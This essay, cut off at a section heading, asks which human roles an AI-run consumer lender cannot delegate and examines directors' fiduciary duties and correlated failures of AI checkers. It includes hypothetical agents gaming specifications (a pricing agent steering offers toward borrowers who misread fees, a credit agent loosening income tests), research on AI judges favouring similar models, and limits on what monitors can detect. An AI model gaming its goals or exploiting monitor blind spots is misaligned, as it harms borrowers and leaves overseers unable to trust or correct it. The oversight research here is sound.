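# Which human roles in an automated firm cannot be delegated, and what fiduciary duties would require

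## The question, and what delegation and fiduciary duty mean

In an automated firm, AI systems make most of the operating and managerial decisions. A consumer lender could become one sooner than most businesses because so much of its work is reading documents and comparing numbers. Suppose a lender uses AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a chain of steps by themselves. A pricing agent sets the interest rate for each applicant, a credit agent approves or refuses the loan, and a compliance agent checks the rates and approvals for breaches of lending law. A chief executive and a shareholder-elected board of directors oversee the agents.

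Now suppose that these agents outperform every employee the lender has or could hire. Fewer borrowers default, and the compliance agent finds breaches that the old compliance department used to miss. Which human roles would remain? The human residual is the set of roles left to people once the firm has handed over everything it can properly hand over. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what it can properly hand over. The lender could dismiss its compliance staff tomorrow, but people dispute whether it would still have a real check on its conduct, who would then decide what the lender is for, and who would answer to borrowers and shareholders if the agents had overcharged half of the customers.

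### Three senses of "non-delegable"

People may mean different things when they say a role cannot be delegated. The simplest meaning is that nobody else is able to do the task. For example, a lender's most experienced underwriter may be the only one who can tell whether a restaurant with chaotic books will repay a loan. This limit is one of capacity, and it lasts until an agent can predict repayment as well as she does.

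A task may also be non-delegable because the act would not count if somebody else performed it. If a model picks a board for the lender, the shareholders still have not elected one, even if the model names exactly the directors they would have chosen. The model lacks standing, the entitlement that makes the choice binding on others. But standing can often be lent. A shareholder may appoint a proxy to vote in her name, and the vote then counts because she authorized it. Only she could give that authorization, though giving it may take far less work than working out how to vote.

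When lawyers call a duty non-delegable, they usually mean that someone else may do the task, but whoever held the duty remains responsible for it. For example, a lender that hires an agency to collect overdue loans may still have to answer to its regulator if the agency threatens borrowers unlawfully. This can be true even if the agency is as good at collecting debts as the lender, and even though its work counts as real collection.

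Better systems directly threaten only the roles that rest on capacity. If a lender's agent never made an unlawful threat, the lender would have less to answer for but would still be responsible for the agent's conduct. The indirect effects could still be large. Shareholders who come to trust a model may sign a permanent authorization and never review it, and an officer who answers for ten thousand decisions a day without reading any of them is responsible for them only in a weak sense.

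The law can also reserve a role for people, whether or not capacity, standing or responsibility requires a human in it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but the rule alone shows only what the law now permits. Legislatures can change it, and a bill in Argentina concerns companies designed to run without people.

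### Principal, delegation and accountability

The principal is the person or institution on whose behalf someone does a task and who may set or change its goal. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or system, with or without the responsibility for it. Some writers include more in the definition. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for networks of AI agents, describes good delegation as a series of decisions that transfers authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. That suits engineers who want every party in a network to know what it has taken on, but it suits the lender's case less well. Whether responsibility can pass to an AI agent at all is one of the points in dispute, and the definition should leave that open.

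Their framework does cover a case that the familiar picture of a manager and her software misses, in which an AI agent delegates to another agent or to a person. At the lender, an agent that coordinates the others might pass a bank statement to a smaller model and ask a human clerk to telephone the applicant's employer. The coordinating agent is then a delegator but not a principal, since it works on the lender's behalf and has no right to change the lender's goals. Such chains of delegation can be dangerous when they are long. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from organization theory, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. If the board asks for more lending to small businesses, the coordinating agent may turn the request into a monthly number of loans, and the credit agent may reach that number by loosening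 its test of income, which the board never asked for, even though each agent followed the instructions it received.

Economists have long studied a related issue, the principal-agent problem, which arises when the person doing a task has different motives from the principal and can hide information. For example, an employee on commission may push through a bad loan. An AI agent can go wrong even without a private motive, because the problem can lie in the goal people give it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare designing an AI system to drafting a contract. A designer cannot write a reward that captures everything she wants, just as a contract cannot cover every contingency. Even when an agent is plainly optimizing, its designer therefore cannot be sure what it is optimizing for.

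This matters for the specification, the written statement of what a system is supposed to do, which others use to check its work. Suppose the lender's specification for the pricing agent is to maximize profit within the law. The agent might find that borrowers who misread the fee schedule are especially profitable, and steer offers toward them. This would pass a check against the specification. Only someone who knew what the board had wanted, or could say what it should want, would object.

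Accountability means having to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The credit agent can print its reasons for refusing an applicant, and they may be better than a loan officer's, but accountability also requires someone with the power to judge those reasons and a party who can bear the consequences.

### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of someone entrusted with another's affairs to act carefully and loyally on the other's behalf. Trustees owe it to beneficiaries, lawyers to their clients, and directors and officers to their company. An ordinary lender generally does not owe it to borrowers, because the law treats a loan as a bargain in which each side looks after its own interests. The law protects borrowers in other ways, such as rules on disclosure and discrimination. The fiduciary question at the automated lender is therefore mainly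 what the directors and officers owe the company when they hand its decisions to agents.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. Directors who adopted the credit agent based on a vendor's slides, without asking how it had performed on loans like their own, would struggle to show that they had met this duty. The duty concerns how directors decide more than how the decision turns out, so a well-prepared board may have met it even if the model it adopted later loses money.

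The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A chief executive who quietly bought the pricing agent from a business she partly owned would breach that duty even if the agent was good.

The duty of oversight (in Delaware, the Caremark duty) requires directors and officers to maintain a working monitoring system and act on its warnings. At the lender, this covers how the compliance agent's findings reach the board and what the board does with them. Having a compliance agent would not meet the duty if nobody opened its reports, even if every report were correct.

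### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in* the loop when an action needs a person's approval before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs off on each loan that the credit agent proposes. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the agent grants standard loans and an officer monitors the totals and takes over unusual cases. A human is *out* of the loop when the agent approves and pays out every loan and no one is in a position to intervene in time.

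Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, set out a similar scale for small and medium-sized companies. At level 2 a system only prepares decisions; at level 3 an agent uses the firm's tools subject to human approval; at level 4 it handles standard cases alone and escalates the exceptions; level 5 is full autonomy with minimal human intervention. They advise such companies to aim for levels 2 to 4, and they list legal commitments and autonomous high-value payments among the unsuitable places to start. A loan is a legal commitment and often a large payment, so the imagined lender has gone well past their advice. Koch and Wellbrock base this advice on a synthesis of other people's studies and acknowledge that they have no new field data.

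A firm may sensibly use different arrangements for different decisions. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the degree of control depend on, among other things, how easily someone can verify the result and how easily the firm can undo it. The lender can withdraw a quoted rate before the applicant accepts it. Money is harder to recover once it has been paid out, and an applicant refused by mistake may have lost a house before anybody notices.

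The three labels also don't specify how much a person in or on the loop actually sees. Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a human. People are on the loop here in the sense that they can step in, but they read only about one in two thousand flagged transcripts. Involving people more closely also causes delays. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and any firm that watches its costs will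 be tempted to shorten that wait.

### How much firms delegate now

The automated lender is still well ahead of ordinary practice. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, run in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said that their company was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. These are respondents' own accounts of their employers, and a company counts if it scales agents in a single function, so the 40% is weak evidence of what share of decisions agents make. The figures for individual functions are lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the highest as 12% of respondents, for IT, with software engineering at 10% and manufacturing at 3%. Anthropic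 also counted how often agents built on its public programming interface used a tool. About half of those uses came from software engineering and only a few percent from finance, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*.

Anthropic's own research and development lies near the other extreme. On September 17, 2026, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Mint. Anthropic added that Claude operates fully autonomously in none of the areas it measured. The index is a prototype built from internal records such as Slack messages, and a Claude-based agent catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind it,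 according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so Claude helped measure its own role. The company also expects the numbers to shift if AI developers agree to coordinate their pace, as it notes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In an outside assessment of development speed, the evaluation group METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers can check little of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

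### The arguments for a human residual

Those who expect some human roles to remain however good the systems become rely on three arguments.

- The argument from independence holds that a check is worth having only so far as its errors are unrelated to the errors of what it checks (its verification independence), and that a person will meet this condition where another AI system may not.
- The argument from standing holds that some goals have authority only because a party entitled to choose them did so, which makes choosing them an act of constitutive objective-setting, so that a system might propose such a goal but could not set it.
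- The argument from accountability holds that somebody must be in a position to explain the firm's decisions, face judgment and bear the consequences, and that an AI system cannot occupy that position.

One reply to all of these arguments is that some human role may well remain, but a much smaller one than people usually claim. Perhaps someone would occasionally choose goals and a named person would answer for the results, but nobody would read individual loans.

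The argument from standing concerns acts that would not count if someone else performed them, and the argument from accountability concerns responsibility that stays with the delegator when the task is handed over. Independence is harder to classify. It depends on how two agents' errors are related, although it seems at first to be a matter of capacity. The lender's compliance agent could become far more skilled, and its remaining mistakes could still overlap with the credit agent's.

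## Why a firm's automated checks can fail together

Suppose an auditor plants errors in the lender's loan files and the compliance agent finds nine out of ten of them. The credit agent's own errors may be harder to find than the planted ones, especially if the credit agent and the compliance agent run on similar models. More than one in ten of the credit agent's errors could then get through, though the board would probably conclude from the test that only one in ten does. The argument from independence depends on how much the detection rates for the two kinds of error differ, which can be measured.

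### The coincident-failure model

Eckhardt and Lee developed the underlying model in 1985 for sets of programs that different people had written to the same requirements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems that write and check software. The model also applies to loan files with little change.

Let X be a file picked at random from those the lender receives. For a particular file x, b(x) is the chance that the credit agent makes a given kind of error, and t(x) is the chance that the compliance agent misses that error if it is there. Assume that, within any one file, a slip by the credit agent does not itself make a miss by the compliance agent more likely. The share of all files that end up with an undetected error is then

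P(escape) = E[b(X)t(X)] = E[b(X)] E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)),

where E stands for the average over all files. The product E[b(X)] E[t(X)] is what people calculate when they multiply the two error rates together. The covariance term, Cov, is positive when the files on which the credit agent tends to err are also the files on which the compliance agent tends to miss errors. More errors then escape than the multiplication predicts.

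Suppose the credit agent makes errors on 4% of files, and the compliance agent misses 10% of the errors that the auditor planted at random. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 4 undetected errors per 1,000 files. Suppose someone then rereads 1,000 files by hand and finds that the credit agent made 40 errors, of which the compliance agent missed 18, or 45%.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ (rho), is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected if the two systems failed independently. Here it is 18 divided by 4, or 4.5, which is also the ratio of the two miss rates, 45% and 10%. A ρ of 1 means that the systems fail independently, and a ρ above 1 means that they tend to fail together. ρ can fall below 1 if the checker is especially good at catching this agent's mistakes.

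Both agents could be competent and honest and still produce these numbers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed with irregular incomes, and both agents find their files difficult.

| | Irregular income | All other files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Credit agent's errors | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Of these, missed by the compliance agent | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Share of planted errors missed | 50% | 0% | 10% |

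The compliance agent misses half the errors in difficult files and none in the rest. The auditor tested it by planting errors evenly across the files, so only a fifth were in difficult ones and the agent missed 10% overall. But 36 of the credit agent's 40 errors are in difficult files, so the compliance agent misses 18 of the 40, or 45%.

The board would have trouble noticing this from the compliance agent's reports, which list the 22 errors it caught. Directors who trusted the 10% figure would infer that there had been about 24 errors and that the agent had missed two or three.

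The value of ρ depends on where the auditor plants errors. If the auditor had planted them only in the difficult files, the compliance agent would have missed half of them and ρ would have been 0.9, even though the same 18 errors would have escaped. Ghanem warns that ρ is only as good as the test cases behind it, and recommends calculating it separately for each kind of error, because a checker may be independent of an agent on some kinds but not on others.

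ρ can also be high when very few errors escape. Suppose better models brought the credit agent's error rate down to 1%, and the compliance agent missed 2% of planted errors and 20% of the credit agent's own. ρ would rise to 10, while escapes would fall from 18 per 1,000 files to 2. The lender would be much safer than before but would still have ten times as many escapes as its own tests implied, which matters to a board deciding how many other safeguards it can remove.

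### Separate vendors and separate departments

Firms usually try to make checks independent through their organizational structure. According to Ghanem, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Even if the lender gave the compliance agent its own staff, budget and reporting line to the board, the agent might still run on the same model as the credit agent.

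Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for what two such systems have in common, including their training data, model family, training methods, and surrounding tools and prompts. Sharing these should raise ρ because a language model's training shapes which readings it rates as likely. If the credit agent reads a one-off bonus as regular salary, it does so because its training made that reading likely. A compliance agent with the same training will tend to rate the same reading as likely, and so let it pass.

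Buying the compliance agent from another vendor removes only part of the overlap, because vendors train on much of the same public text and test on the same benchmarks, and some build on a common base model. Ghanem cites Tihanyi and colleagues' analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors.

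Some overlap in the agents' errors has nothing to do with their models. If both agents receive bank statements through the same document reader, and the reader drops minus signs, both will treat an overdraft as savings. If the lender's written credit policy omits a type of debt, both agents will leave it out, and each will be correct according to the policy. Ghanem concludes that a firm has to measure ρ for each pair of systems, and repeat the measurement whenever it changes either model.

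This account is plausible, but nobody has yet tested its main claim. Ghanem writes about software security, where models now build code, defend it by monitoring and hardening it, and test it by attacking it. Ghanem hypothesizes that models sharing a substrate will fail together across all three roles, and says that the article "reports no new experiment". The hypothesis would be refuted if, for builders and checkers with the same substrate, ρ were statistically indistinguishable from 1 across the various kinds of flaw. Existing experiments mostly address a narrower question, how often two systems doing the *same* job go wrong on the same case.

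### Programs written to the same specification

The oldest of these experiments used people. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the finished programs vote on each answer. This works very well if the programs fail independently, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design. Working without communicating with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

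Ron and colleagues repeated this with AI coding agents and the original specification. They combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 opening tests and went on to the full test of a million inputs. Most performed very well, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

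Using different agent systems did not prevent this. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different systems and had each failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The specification asks whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. The most common cause of failure was computing the circle that passes *through* all three, which can be far too large when the points lie nearly in a line. The two circles are identical for many triangles, so a program with this mistake can easily pass 200 tests. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. None of the Codex programs admitted to the main test failed.

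The experiment used a single specification and one attempt per combination, so the figure of 429 could have been quite different with another task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three tests out of ten, they would share an average of 3 × 3 / 10, or 0.9, failures by chance. If they fail the same three, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average.

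Across all pairs, the overlap averaged about two standard deviations above chance, and an average of 65.9% of the pairs for each problem differed significantly from independence. For edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, the figures rose to 3.4 standard deviations and 71.8%. This should worry a lender, because its edge cases are applicants, such as someone with one month of work history, for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

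Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 partly correct programs made the same mistake, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on the overall dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Similarly, two loan agents could fail on different applicants while both treating overtime pay as permanent income. Comparing their failed cases would then make them look more independent than they are.

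Neither experiment shows by itself that shared training is to blame. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written by students, without a shared model, and still failed together because some parts of a task are hard for everybody. A comparison by Nogueira and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They measured the reliability gained by a majority vote among five programs, as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The vote achieved 44% of that gain when the programs came from a mixture of models, and 24% when all five came from one model. The problems were equally hard in both cases, so the difference is good evidence that using the same model adds some correlation. Failures were still correlated after mixing models, which is why the vote achieved only 44% of the gain.

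### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

A firm might hope that this problem will disappear as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a trend in the other direction. Measuring it takes some care, because good models agree a lot simply by being right. Two models that are each correct 90% of the time will both be correct on 81% of questions even if they are wholly independent. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

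κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 80% agreement and two models agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.5. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, to rule out similarity caused by a company reusing its own work. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, which suggests that difficulty is not the main explanation.

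Another experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to the lender's situation because one model checks another. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the marked models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A compliance agent with this bias would be most lenient toward the credit agent whose mistakes most resemble its own. These results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

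The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so later evidence matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports their findings. In its largest sample, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two responses is better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges within Google's Gemini family, so for this task, choosing a different provider made almost no difference. Pairing a leading model with a weaker, openly released one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

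Average pairwise correlations may even understate the risk that all of a firm's checks fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the sample included only one model per provider. If the same is true of loan files, a lender with five checkers from five vendors could measure modest correlations between them and still have a small group of files that all five get wrong.

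Other evidence contradicts the trend. In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. The least correlated pair scored 0.80 on their measure, and the most correlated pairs, made up of weak models, reached 2.40. Weak models tended to make the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, and strong models avoided them. However, the experiment did not include the largest frontier models, and several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Over 62 tasks, the errors of its two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another.

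*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations than that 0.12. It had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 events, and their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, although the models come from three companies. Some of these questions may have leaked into the training data, and the two papers may have used different versions of Claude and Gemini. Even so, the correlation seems to depend heavily on the task, since Claude and Gemini looked almost independent on one set of tasks and almost interchangeable on the other.

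Researchers also disagree about which shared errors to count. Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so two models that choose the same one may have little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models in the sample to estimate how strongly each question pulls models toward the same wrong answer, and counts only the agreement above that level. Studies that skip this step will tend to find more shared failure. For a lender, however, the distinction may not matter much, because a mistaken assumption that loan officers often make does the same damage whether the two agents learned it from the same data or arrived at it separately.

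The evidence is strong that models fail together more often than chance would predict, but weak on whether this gets worse as they improve. Goel and colleagues may well be right about question-answering and judging, where most of their support lies, while programming behaves differently. None of these experiments used loan files or measured ρ for an agent and its checker in a working firm. A lender that wanted to rely on its compliance agent would have to test the agent with planted errors and have someone reread a sample of the lender's own files.

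### What a monitor cannot learn from the record

In the misses discussed so far, the evidence was in the file and the compliance agent misread it. Sometimes the evidence is not in the file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a short result about such cases in *The Ineliminable Anchor*.

They consider an AI system whose principal has set a goal for it. The system's internal record contains everything the system can read: its inputs, intermediate steps, outputs and logs, along with any code or specification available to it. The system has drifted if it is serving a different goal from the one the principal set. A monitor reads only this record. To *certify* the system, the monitor must report "no drift" when, and only when, the system has not drifted, in every run that could occur under the stated conditions.

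Proposition 1 states that if two possible runs leave the same record, and only one of them has drifted, no such monitor can certify both correctly. The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong for one of the runs.

Li and colleagues illustrate the condition with a coding agent that reaches the service it is updating only through an alias, where a hidden setting determines which service the alias refers to. Something similar could happen at the lender if the board ordered refunds for overcharged customers. An agent sends each payment to a payment service under the label "refunds" and receives the message "accepted". The service may then pass the money to the customers, or a faulty setting there may send it to an account that belongs to the lender. The agent's instructions, actions and logs are the same in both runs, so a compliance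 agent that reads only the logs must pass both or reject both. Rejecting both would catch the faulty run but would also wrongly flag the one in which the customers got their money.

Adding monitors does not help, because ten compliance agents from ten vendors would all receive the same logs, and a vote among them would be one more calculation from those logs. A more intelligent monitor would not do better either, since the proof does not depend on how the monitor works.

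Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether the system will keep its goal forever, given its description. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which Turing proved impossible. This matters less to a firm in practice than it might seem to, because simulation can check any fixed period under the theorem's assumptions, and a lender can repeat its checks every quarter.

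Proposition 1 applies only where two such runs are possible, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each deployment. If the task is to confirm that an interest rate stays below a legal cap, and the record includes both numbers, there is no ambiguity to resolve. The proposition also concerns only perfect certification, so a monitor that detects most drift can still be well worth having.

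The proposition does not show that the missing information must come from a person. It shows only that the information must separate the cases that the record leaves mixed together, so that any two runs with the same record and the same outside information call for the same verdict. Li and colleagues' examples of such information include authenticated identities and reliable labels. At the lender, a daily list of deposits from the customers' banks would show where the refunds went, and an ordinary program could compare it with the list of payments. Li and colleagues do hold that human judgment is indispensable, but they base this on who may authorize and revise a system's goals.

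## Whether the independent check has to be a person

Correlated errors give the lender's board a reason to want a checker whose mistakes differ from the credit agent's, but that checker need not be a person. Ghanem treats this possibility as the strongest objection to the case for human oversight and cites evidence that checking can work without people. The rules barred human involvement in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in real software and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

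People also make the same mistakes as one another, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Ghanem replies that the relevant overlap is between the checker's mistakes and those of the system it checks. People and language models learn from different data by different processes, so a loan officer's mistakes should overlap less with the credit agent's than another model's would. Ghanem cites evidence that altered inputs which reliably fool machine classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and much less even then. That evidence comes from a task very different from reviewing loan files, and Ghanem accepts that a firm must measure ρ for a person and an agent just as it would for two agents.

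### Models of different lineage

The easiest substitute to buy is a model from another developer. Ron and colleagues tested how well several such models work together. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 missile-launch programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that voting is useful even though the programs' failures are correlated.

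The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the remaining groups failed about 416 times each on average, and the worst failed 419 times. In those groups, two programs with the same mistake, typically the wrong circle, probably outvoted the third. A firm choosing three programs at random would therefore have had roughly a one in three chance of getting a group that voted for the shared mistake almost every time it mattered.

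Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller gain across their programming problems, where a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

Voting suits a firm that needs a single answer, but a checker only has to flag problems, so the lender could investigate any file that even one checker flagged. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93.

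Litvak did not count false alarms, which pooling tends to increase. If ten checkers each wrongly flagged 3% of sound files, together they could wrongly flag as many as 30%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones models make themselves, for the reasons given earlier. Still, the result is good evidence that different models catch different errors.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A loan file can also mislead by omission, even if every document in it is accurate. Five models from five developers may all find no inconsistency in a file that leaves out a second mortgage.

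### Rules, proofs and outside auditors

An ordinary program can catch some omissions easily. If the lender requires a credit-bureau report in every file, a checklist can reject any file without one. Another program can recalculate each monthly payment from the amount, rate and term. Neither program learned from the text used to train the credit agent, so neither is likely to share its misreadings. Ghanem argues that such tools provide the independence firms need, but only for the kinds of error someone designed them to catch. The payment program would not detect that the credit agent had counted a one-off bonus as salary.

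Formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been proved in this way. A lender could hardly prove that a language model always reads bank statements correctly, because nobody can specify exactly what a correct reading is in every case. But the lender could put a small program between the pricing agent and the customers to block any rate above the legal cap, and prove that this program works whatever errors the pricing agent makes.

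The proof would still depend on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware and other software. Suppose an arrangement fee legally counts as interest, but the specification doesn't include it. The program would then approve unlawful loans while meeting its specification. Ghanem concludes that as firms hand more checking to such tools, the remaining question is increasingly whether the specification is right.

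The lender could also hire an outside auditor that runs its own AI systems. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, lists three conditions for an independent audit. The auditor must be independent of the company, have unrestricted access to its records, and apply a standard set by an outside authority. An auditor with no stake in the lender has less reason to overlook a profitable but unlawful fee, and one that can get deposit records from customers' banks could discover that refunds never arrived. An external standard might include a type of debt that the lender's credit policy had left out.

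But none of the three concerns the model that the auditor uses. An auditor could satisfy them all and still misread the bonus just as the credit agent did. Separate firms in the credit industry already rely on the same systems. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) examines 24.4 million US mortgage applications in six states between 2019 and 2023. Two underwriting systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of all automated credit decisions each year, and over a third of lenders sent more than 99% of theirs through a single provider. Han notes that the data establish shared use but not shared failure. A board that hires an auditor for its independence should still ask which models the auditor's systems run on.

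### How often people catch AI errors

After all this, some errors would remain that no rule covers and several models miss. A person might catch them, but people have a long record of checking machines badly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that it affects experts as well as novices and resists training. Ghanem also cites a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

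In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how many AI errors reviewers catch. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points off on a five-point scale. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them that any scores had been altered. They analyzed the 26 planted errors that a reviewer could verify from the video itself. The reviewers caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores.

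Suppose a loan officer did equally well on the lender's 1,000 files, 40 of which contained an error by the credit agent. She would catch about 18 of the 40 errors, fewer than the 22 the compliance agent caught, and would also flag 96 sound files. But if her misses were unrelated to the compliance agent's, she would catch about 8 of the 18 errors it missed. A mediocre reviewer can therefore be well worth having if she does not tend to miss the same errors. Dong and colleagues did not measure this overlap for planted errors. Their experiment was also small and covered a single task, so the 44% is only a rough guide.

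AI assistance also reduced these reviewers' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the scores that the researchers had not altered. However, the researchers had drawn partly on the AI's comments when deciding which scores were correct.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a clearer benefit in a setting closer to lending. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court may rule for the plaintiff by default, and a reviewer has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, including proof that the plaintiff owns the debt. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and took over 25% less time per requirement. Their precision, the share of the items they identified that were correct, generally improved, and there was no evidence that they missed more.

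This may be partly because the assistant in that study supplied citations. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. If this applies to lending, a loan officer could do her job better with a link to the relevant payslip, but worse with a page of fluent reasons from the credit agent.

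Lumbroso also points out that a firm which records only approvals cannot tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The proposed remedy is to record, with every important decision, the condition that would have reversed it. If the credit agent's stated reason for refusing an applicant is that her income was below $3,000 a month, a clerk can raise her income in a copy of the file and see whether the decision changes. The clerk can test the stated reason this way without understanding the model, but the test would not show that $3,000 was the right threshold.

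AI reviewers can be complacent too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed briefs drafted by another AI and could look up figures, though each lookup took time. The experimenters told it that 3% of drafts were defective when the true share was 30%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no wrong figures reached the client. The experiment tested only one reviewer model, and its instructions stated how much time lookups took. The result still suggests that AI reviewers have one advantage, because a firm can correct a model's expectations by changing a sentence in its instructions, while a loan officer forms hers over months of reading files with nothing wrong in them.

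### Keeping a reviewer independent

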